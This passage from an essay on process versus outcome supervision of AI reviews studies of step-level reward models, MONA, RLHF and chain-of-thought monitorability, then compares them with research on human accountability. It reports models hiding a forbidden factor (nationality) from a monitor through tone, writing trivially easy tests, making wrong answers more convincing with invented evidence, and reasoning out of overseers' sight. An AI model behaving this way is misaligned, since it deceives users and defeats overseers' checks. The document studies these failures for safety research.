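The first two models got about the same number of answers right, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly notice a difference. But out of 1,000 problems, the model that learned from answers alone would give about 151 right answers with a false step, compared with about 89 for the model that imitated people. The exact figures are uncertain. The 19.8% is an average of two human raters' judgments, and it would be 7.9% if both had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

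The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet choosing solutions with it cut the share of right answers that rested on flawed reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, almost as low as with the process reward model. Its judgments of steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. If so, a model can learn to check reasoning from final-answer labels alone.

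Step checking also helped identify which questions the system should not answer. When a process reward model chose the solutions, letting the system decline the 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest cut the error rate from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a more capable model, harder competition problems and far more step labels. For each of 500 problems, their process reward model picked the solution it scored highest out of 1,860, and 78.2% of its picks had the correct answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

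Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label varied. Step labels again produced the better reward model. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a model learns much more from being told where a solution failed than from being told only that it failed. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found similar accuracy for the two methods because that study used only about 10,000 step labels.

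Safer training methods often make a model less capable, but process supervision seemed to make it more capable. However, Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they don't report how many correct answers depended on a false step. They also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Learning from answers alone

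Later reasoning models nevertheless learned mostly from final answers. A program can check an answer to a mathematics problem with very little computation, and developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Fan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning became increasingly important for language models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. According to Palandye and colleagues, most work with verifiable rewards scores only the final answer. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites a finding that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in the two datasets mentioned above.

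Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that step labels may not be necessary even in theory. They compare data that list a reward for every step with data that list only the total for each solution. They prove that a learner can estimate step rewards from the totals, and then use them to predict how well a new strategy for choosing steps would do. Up to a constant, the error in that prediction is at most

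H^1.5 × √(C × log(R ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of solutions in the data, H is the number of steps in each, R is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is, in the worst case, how many times more likely the new strategy is than the old one to reach a given situation and take a given step there. If solutions become twice as long, keeping the same bound on the error takes eight times as much data. That increase is substantial, but the amount of data needed grows polynomially (as a power of the length), whereas a simpler analysis would suggest that it can grow exponentially.

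The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the step taken, and that the data cover the situations the new strategy will meet. The last assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Suppose training makes a model twice as likely to take each of 20 steps. In a maze, many routes pass through the same junctions, so C can stay near 2. In a written solution, the current situation includes everything written so far, so the model becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to reach the end of that particular solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that generate text one piece at a time.

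The theorem also concerns how much data training needs, not whether final answers are the right thing to reward. A developer who rewards only the answer to the tablet problem meets the first assumption by placing the whole reward on the last step. But this reward doesn't penalize solution A's mistake of adding instead of multiplying.

Jia and colleagues also show how to turn outcomes into step rewards without changing which strategy is best. Each step should be rewarded by how much it improves the expected result. If a solution has a 60% chance of success before a step and an 80% chance after it, the step earns 0.2. Rewarding the 80% itself, as some methods do, can favor a worse strategy.

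Fan and colleagues trained models to find false steps without giving them any step labels. Their model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is correct. Training rewards only that last prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. In a separate comparison, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone.

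This works because checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. Fan and colleagues express the idea as a lower bound on how much the model's thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ difficulty of judging the outcome − outcome errors − uncertainty about the outcome once the steps are known

In mathematics, the last term is small because a solution with only valid steps almost always ends correctly. But an agent that searches the web can fail by leaving something out, even if it takes no clearly wrong step. On a test with such tasks, the same model's success at finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Training can also go wrong in mathematics, where one older model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its judgments of steps improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut.

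These models evaluate solutions that other models wrote, so the results don't show that a model trained on its own final answers will reason soundly. Palandye and colleagues tested that more directly with a very small model on GSM8K. It answered 33.1% of problems correctly before training, 53.8% after training on outcomes and 63.7% after training on steps. But when they checked its reasoning on 45 problems, the chain of thought was valid for 22% after training on steps and 40% after training on outcomes. In their abstract, they claim the opposite, that step rewards produced more valid reasoning.

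The step-trained model tended to write long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Its grader had rewarded numbers that matched the reference solution, which a model can produce without a coherent argument. Giving the steps 90% of the weight and the answer 10% produced the highest rate of valid reasoning (60%) and nearly the same accuracy as steps alone (61.1%). The percentages are rough because there were only 45 problems, but rewarding steps clearly doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

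### Why Ought wanted to avoid distant rewards

Ought required process supervision to work even for long-range questions with no outcome data. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help them in the long run can't wait for the result. They can instead look for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial, ask whether its participants were similar to them, and combine the findings. A person can judge how well each of these short tasks was done without knowing the final answer, so a developer can train a model to do them.

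If developers rely on outcomes instead, AI will improve fastest where feedback arrives quickly. Ought's examples include keeping people watching videos and persuading them in short conversations. AI could then become very persuasive before it can help much with long-term policy.

Ought also worries about outcome measures themselves. Developers can't specify everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as profit or user ratings. A system can then earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, which is called reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction, which might steer users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, an action that changes a user's preferences gets no credit for higher ratings later.

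### MONA: a test of the stricter idea

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action at step i that maximizes the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that sets up a large reward ten steps later becomes more likely, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA drops the later rewards and maximizes only

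rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the future. The model can still learn long-term plans, but training encourages only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues created the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time. Another model penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for the decision did not affect how the model learned to write summaries.

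With ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than was possible without using nationality, although its summaries almost never drew a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but for an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the decisions changed. With MONA, accuracy stayed near the 70% possible from cash flow, and changing the nationality made no difference.

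An English applicant who read her summary would have found a plausible reason for the refusal and no mention of her nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead, so the penalty wasn't what made the model hide its use of nationality. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

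In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. These settings are simplified, and in this one the researchers instructed the model to program badly at first so that training had room to improve it.

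The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with approval based on results. A fixed copy of a model made a decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Math-Shepherd scores steps in much the same way, by finishing the solution from each step and checking the answer. This inexpensive way to score steps for the first kind of process supervision can therefore undo the benefit of the second kind.

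One drawback of MONA is that a model trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer would have approved. One of the moves the Go program AlphaGo used to beat the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts at first. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing a program that simply lists the expected test answers or a summary that merely impresses the overseer. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

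Good approval may be hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the simplest of the original settings, a grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole and can earn a second reward by blocking a camera. With perfect approval, the agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. When a learned model gave the approval instead, the best version prevented all cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot, and a better approval model might improve the result.

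### Are readable steps safer?

Ivan Vendrov questioned whether human-readable processes stay easy to understand as they grow. A programmer can read any line of a program thousands of lines long and still fail to predict what the whole program will do. Vendrov thought a machine learning system's behavior might be easier to predict if one knows what result it was optimized for and in what environment. Both human-readable processes and machine learning systems can fail on unusual inputs, but a computer can search automatically for inputs that make a machine learning system fail. On this view, people should spend their limited time defining the desired outcome better rather than supervising complicated processes.

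The loan experiment gives this objection some support. Anyone who knew that training rewarded accurate decisions, and that nationality predicted them perfectly, could have guessed that the model would use nationality. Reading its summaries one at a time would not have revealed this. The researchers confirmed it by changing the nationality and watching the result, which is a test of outcomes.

But a better definition of the outcome helps only with problems that someone has thought of, and it describes behavior best in the training environment. A reader of Ought's essay made this second point, arguing that developers who optimize for results without understanding how a system gets them risk failure in new conditions.

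That reader was answering a different objection, that companies would abandon readable processes under commercial pressure. Ought concedes that training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve that measure, though the system's parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier, more structured ones. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made it harder to understand. The objector asked why the people running such a system would build in that rule when dropping it would improve their results.

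### From mathematics to medicine, law and finance

Mathematics is unusually well suited to training on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues point out that a false step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward sound steps. In other fields, bad methods can produce good results, as when manipulating users raises their satisfaction. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

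In medicine, a false step can repeatedly lead to right answers. The stroke system that relied on the make of scanner could be right for thousands of patients at the same hospital, whereas Solution A worked because of a coincidence between two numbers, and its mistake would soon show up on other problems. In other areas of medicine, such as breast imaging, developers may lack reliable outcomes to train on.

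Doctors could label the steps instead, but every expert can approve a step that is false. For example, surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy would have approved a model's reasoning in favor of it. The steps a model writes may also not reflect how it reached its answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution.

In finance, outcomes are plentiful but noisy. Unlike a sound solution to a math word problem, which is rewarded every time, a sound method of forecasting the market often goes unrewarded. Training can still identify a better method, but it needs far more examples than in mathematics, and the market may change before enough are available. Loan repayments are a less noisy measure, but lenders see them only for the applicants they accept. The MONA experiment shows that a model can also become more accurate at lending by using information it shouldn't use.

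A developer could reward a sentencing model when defendants don't reoffend, but preventing crime is only one aim of a sentence. If the developer rewarded the model's reasoning steps instead, lawyers could check whether a cited case exists and supports the point, which is closer to checking arithmetic than deciding how much weight a defendant's youth deserves. The two raters in Uesato and colleagues' study often disagreed about false steps in grade-school arithmetic, and judges would probably disagree more about the steps of a sentencing decision.

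## What happens when human approval becomes the training signal

When nobody has a list of right answers, a developer can train a model to give advice that people approve of more. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters score or compare a sample of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

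Approval can rise while correctness doesn't. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. After training, the model is still right 70% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and raters approve 40% of them:

approval before = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%

approval after = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%

The developer sees approval rise 6 points, but the share of approved answers that are right has fallen from 91% (63 of 69) to 84% (63 of 75). Someone who acts only on approved answers now acts on 12 wrong ones per 100 questions instead of 6. Even if the model got worse in training and was right only 65% of the time, raters would approve 72.5% of its answers, up from 69%.

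A model can learn to make wrong answers convincing without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and when the model can't work out the right answer, a more convincing wrong one may be the only way to score higher.

### Raters who missed more mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

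The table shows how training changed their judgments. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
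| Programming, passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate than before training. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own few tests.

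Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models were right more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models argued poorly for their answers, and raters often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval would have preferred the ones that had learned to persuade.

The size of the effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score arguments only on how they sounded.

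Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task that used chatbot users' preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return. So the original result also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

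They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two settings. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

The dispute suggests that the danger is greatest when the person rating an answer lacks the information to check it. When the model and its grader both had the full passage, giving the right answer was a good way to earn a high score. Patients rating advice about an unfamiliar symptom, or savers rating a retirement plan, are more like the grader who never saw the passage.

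### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can instead reward a model for answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

Researchers first trained a model only to get right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

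Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did.

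The sneaky solutions exposed weaknesses in the verifier, which learned from these solutions in the next round. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful ones were right much more often. But they were right less often than those of the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

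The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth as much, later training became unstable. With an equally large verifier, the prover was accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues think that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

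They also trained provers only to convince the verifier, to test what happens when approval is all that counts. They counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy dropped below 20%. In the early rounds, such attacks still succeeded against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Larger verifiers and those with more training were harder to fool.

This approach depends on having correct answers to train on. Without them, a developer couldn't tell whether a convincing solution was helpful or sneaky.

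Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that a judge in such experiments gets credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if the judge objected to a sound step and missed the real mistake. Such a judge may do much worse on other problems. They therefore collected long solutions, with errors marked by experts, in five areas including medicine. In some areas, the experts were better at finding errors than the best AI models of the time.

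Recchia and colleagues also see a risk in training models through debate, where two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. A model may recognize the right answer from patterns it can't put into words. If another answer is easier to defend, training may teach the model to choose that one. For example, a radiology model might detect a cancer from subtle textures across a scan but find it easier to argue that no single spot looks suspicious. Rewarding the better argument would then make the diagnosis worse.

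### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by working in whatever way works best and then writing a separate solution that people can check. That solution may not describe how the model found the answer.

A chain of thought may also fail to describe how a model reached its answer, because the model can do part of the work in internal calculations that never appear as text. Training on final answers rewards text that leads to right answers, and training on approval rewards text that raters like. Neither directly rewards an accurate account of how the model got there. The loan summaries that signaled nationality through tone were readable and plausible, but they left out the fact that determined the decision.

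The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how much models can do without writing anything down. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

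This doesn't show that any particular chain of thought was unfaithful. But a model has to write out some of its actual reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve without writing. On easier problems, it can reach its answer first and write the reasons afterward. A model that can solve a 40-minute math problem without written reasoning could probably decide many loan applications the same way, so the reasons it gave might have little to do with its decisions.

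OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why this is changing. Monitorability is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. The researchers used two indirect measures, which they call imperfect: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

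Models were better at reasoning without writing out their steps when the underlying model predicted text better, and after some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they wrote. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their chains of thought. By November, the company's researchers expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improved.

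Developers can't avoid all of this by leaving the chain of thought out of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models whose base versions predict text better consistently accomplish more without written reasoning. Better text prediction is a large part of what makes models more capable. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.) reported that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, including through their visible reasoning.

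Process-based supervision could make this worse, because the steps it scores may be the same text that people read to find out what a model is doing. Penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that process supervision may improve safety but may also require training the chain of thought. It leaves open whether the benefits would justify making that reasoning less informative.

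Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, still recommend reading chains of thought as one safeguard among several. They acknowledge that this misses some misbehavior, and they ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitorability.

Some researchers are trying to make chains of thought more informative without rewarding them for looking good. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. For example, a chain of thought that would fit equally well with approving or refusing a loan reveals nothing about the decision. The method doesn't need human labels or a monitor whose approval the model could learn to win.

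They tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative for different reasons, such as training to keep the text short or to get past a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. Unsafe responses also became easier to predict from the chain of thought in models that hadn't been altered in this way.

However, text can predict an answer without explaining it. The tone of the loan summaries predicted the decision very well, but a reader would not have learned that nationality was the reason.

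### Judging work before anyone has results

Ought's stricter form of process supervision rewards steps that people judge to be good before seeing results, so it depends on how good those judgments are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers evidence from AI safety research, where a proposal can take months to carry out and its value may depend on how future systems behave.

Baig and colleagues had a model write research proposals in response to questions such as how to reduce a certain risk. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the two pairs' scores to see whether they reflected more than one pair's shared opinion.

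Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Suppose that one proposal really is better, and that each researcher is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.53

This gives a *p* of about 0.62, so each researcher would be right about 62% of the time. If they share the same prejudices, they could agree this often even if each is right less than 62% of the time.

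Agreement was 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after the discussion. Some of the earlier disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs for the final test. The 77% therefore excludes the close decisions that reviewers often face.

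AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

These scores may understate what both people and models can do. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions.

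The test also measures agreement with experts' preferences, but it doesn't check those preferences against the results of the proposed research. A model trained on these preferences could learn what reviewers like without learning what works. Averaging many reviewers' scores would reduce the effect of misreadings and personal taste, but it wouldn't remove a mistaken belief that most of them share.

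AI has done much better at research where it can measure the results. In a study published by Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in other models. Their best method for reducing deception worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large, so it probably didn't just exploit quirks of the original test.

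### Gaming the results

Such extra checks matter because a model can also learn to exploit a measure of outcomes. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters also tend to write a few simple tests. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. One passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own, which average 34 per problem.

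A financial measure can fail in the same way. If a lender rewards a model for a low default rate, the model can do well by rejecting nearly everyone, even though the lender would lose business.

The table describes how four of these failures look to a developer and what could expose them.

| What training rewards | What goes wrong | What the developer sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
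| Raters' approval | Wrong answers become more convincing | Approval rises | Experts with more time find mistakes in approved answers |
| A narrow measure of results | The model meets the measure without doing the task | The score rises | The score falls on new and broader tests |
| Right final answers | Solutions become hard to read | Accuracy rises, even on new problems | People take longer to check solutions and miss more errors |
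| Reasoning that looks acceptable | The reasoning omits what determined the answer | Fewer suspicious passages | Changing a fact that the reasoning doesn't mention changes the answer |

The third failure involves a real gain in accuracy, so it matters mainly if someone needs to check the solutions or learn from them. The first is harder to notice because it can look like progress. In the opening example, approval rose from 69% to 75% because wrong answers became more convincing. It would have risen by the same amount if the model's accuracy had improved from 70% to about 79% and its wrong answers had not become more convincing.

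A developer could test whether a model had improved or only become more persuasive by having experts check a random sample of approved answers against an independent standard. In 100 approved answers, the experts would find about 6 mistakes if the model had improved and about 16 if it had only become more persuasive. This requires a standard that doesn't depend on how convincing an answer is, and none exists yet for long-range forecasts or untested research proposals.

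## Choosing a form of supervision for an AI advisor

A bank that wants a model to advise its loan officers has to choose a training signal, such as whether past borrowers repaid or how experienced officers rate each step of the model's reasoning. It also has to choose whether to show the officer and the applicant no reasons, a list of factors or a full written argument. Finally, it has to set rules for the decision process, such as whether applicants can correct their file or appeal, and which employee is responsible for the result.

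The bank can change any of these without changing the others, so an applicant can't tell from a refusal letter how the bank trained the model.

Almost all the evidence about acceptance concerns either the reasons people see, as in the citizens' juries, or the procedure, as in the experiments on hearings and appeals. A fair procedure can make an unfavorable decision easier to accept, whichever model is used. *High procedural fairness* reports that in more than 40 studies, people's support for a decision depended less on whether it went their way when they thought the procedure was fair.

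### From acceptance to training

People may accept advice more readily when they recognize the reasoning, but that justifies training models on their reasoning steps only if this training makes the reasons more faithful or easier to check. Greater acceptance alone isn't enough, because a model trained on results can also gain it when reasons are added afterward. In Cadario and colleagues' experiments, a single diagram increased acceptance.

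This is sometimes true. In the MONA loan experiment, training on results led a model to write plausible summaries whose tone signaled nationality, and step-by-step approval prevented this. But Palandye and colleagues' small model reasoned less validly after training on steps than after training on answers. A developer therefore has to test the premise for each system, for instance by changing a fact that the stated reasons leave out and checking whether the advice changes.

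Most jurors wanted the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, but their preference supports outcome-based training only if that training produces the most accurate system. In Lightman and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a reward model trained on labels for individual reasoning steps was better at picking correct answers than one trained on final answers. A hospital that shares the jurors' preference might therefore have reason to train on reasoning steps.

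### Judging people by their process or their results

Employers face a similar choice when they supervise people. They can use process accountability, where employees expect to justify how they reached a decision, or outcome accountability, where employees answer only for how it turned out.

Early laboratory experiments mostly favored process accountability, as Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review found. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) discusses several of these experiments. In one, people who expected to explain their process were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. In another, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people held accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to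 shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but doesn't teach the batter how to swing.

Later studies found that the advantage depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where people can weigh each piece of information separately. The advantage did not extend to tasks where pieces of information matter in combination, as when a symptom is worrying only alongside another.

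*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found no benefit from justification in either kind of task. Participants learned to estimate how toxic bugs were from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. In the first experiment, one group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. When judging new bugs, this group was about as accurate as people who had justified nothing. Having to justify an estimate only lowered people's confidence in it. All participants received feedback and earned money for accuracy, so the experiments tested what justification adds when people already have a reason to get the answer right.

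Patil and colleagues criticize the early experiments because researchers usually told the process group that someone would evaluate their reasoning, but not what that person considered good reasoning. People who don't know what their evaluator wants tend to consider more sides of a question. But employees usually know which procedures their managers approve of, so they can follow a bad procedure and blame it when things go wrong, or pretend to follow a good one, which critics call "cosmetic compliance".

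*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a forecasting tournament that tested both kinds of accountability over a longer period. More than a thousand people forecast up to 137 world events over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. The process standard was a set of guidelines that included looking up how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters who were accountable only for accuracy learned the same guidelines, but nobody judged whether they followed them.

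Forecasters held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters who had to defend their process shared knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable only for accuracy.

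Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines might have helped the process group. The tournament also suited outcome accountability, because most answers arrived within months and no forecaster could influence whether North Korea launched a missile. Someone planning for an event 30 years away wouldn't get the feedback that these forecasters used to improve.

### Where the comparison with training fails

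People infer what others think of them from how they are judged. Patil and colleagues point out that in many experiments the groups judged on their process expected an interview about their thinking, while many groups judged on outcomes could only earn a bonus. Some of the benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from feeling respected. That part of the benefit may not carry over to an AI advisor, because training only makes a model's high-scoring responses more likely.

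People in the early experiments may also have thought more broadly because they didn't know what the evaluator wanted. That uncertainty doesn't last when a developer trains a model on evaluators' ratings, because over thousands of rounds, training fits the model to whatever the evaluators reward, including preferences they never state and may not know they have.

A loan officer whose manager asks for fewer defaults knows not to reject every applicant, but training a model only to reduce defaults would reward it for doing so. Measures of results and approval can both fail this way, so experiments on people probably understate how badly a poor measure of either can go wrong in training.

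The finding about knowledge sharing may apply better to AI advisors, because people read the explanations in both cases. In the tournament, forecasters held accountable for accuracy performed best, but those held accountable for process were more useful to others. A hospital faces a similar problem if its doctors make better use of a less accurate model.

### How much of a model's accuracy people use

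A simple formula shows what that problem involves. If people alone are right in a share *h* of cases, the model is right in a share *a*, and people adopt the model's answer in a share *u*, then

realized accuracy = *h* + *u*(*a* − *h*)

The share *u* is called uptake. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque model is right 92% of the time and has 60% uptake, while a model that explains itself is right 88% of the time and has 85% uptake.

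opaque model: 80% + 0.60 × (92% − 80%) = 87.2%

explained model: 80% + 0.85 × (88% − 80%) = 86.8%

On its own, the opaque model would get 40 more cases right per 1,000 than the explained one, but with these doctors it gets only 4 more. The two models tie when the opaque one's uptake is 6.8 ÷ 12, or about 57%, so a hospital that overestimated uptake by 4 percentage points would choose the wrong model. If training raised the doctors' uptake of the opaque model to 70%, they would be right in 88.4% of cases, more than if they always followed the explained model.

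The formula assumes that people are as likely to adopt the model's wrong answers as its right ones. For questions with two possible answers, a more general version is

realized accuracy = *h* + *s* × *m* − *t* × *p*

Here *m* is the share of cases where only the model is right, and *s* is how often people accept its answer in those cases. *p* is the share where only the person is right, and *t* is how often people give up their correct answer for the model's wrong one. If *s* and *t* are equal, this reduces to the first formula.

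If the model and the doctors make mistakes independently, the opaque model is right and the doctor is wrong in 18.4% of cases (92% × 20%), while the doctor is right and the model is wrong in 6.4% (8% × 80%). For the explained model, these shares are 17.6% and 9.6%. The table shows how the result depends on which advice doctors accept.

| Model and how doctors use it | Accepted when only the model is right | Accepted when only the doctor is right | Realized accuracy |
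|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, doctors can't tell when it is wrong | 60% | 60% | 87.2% |
| Explained, doctors can't tell when it is wrong | 85% | 85% | 86.8% |
| Explained, reasons expose some errors | 85% | 60% | 89.2% |
| Explained, reasons make errors more convincing | 85% | 95% | 85.8% |
| Opaque, doctors can check its answers against the scan | 60% | 30% | 89.1% |

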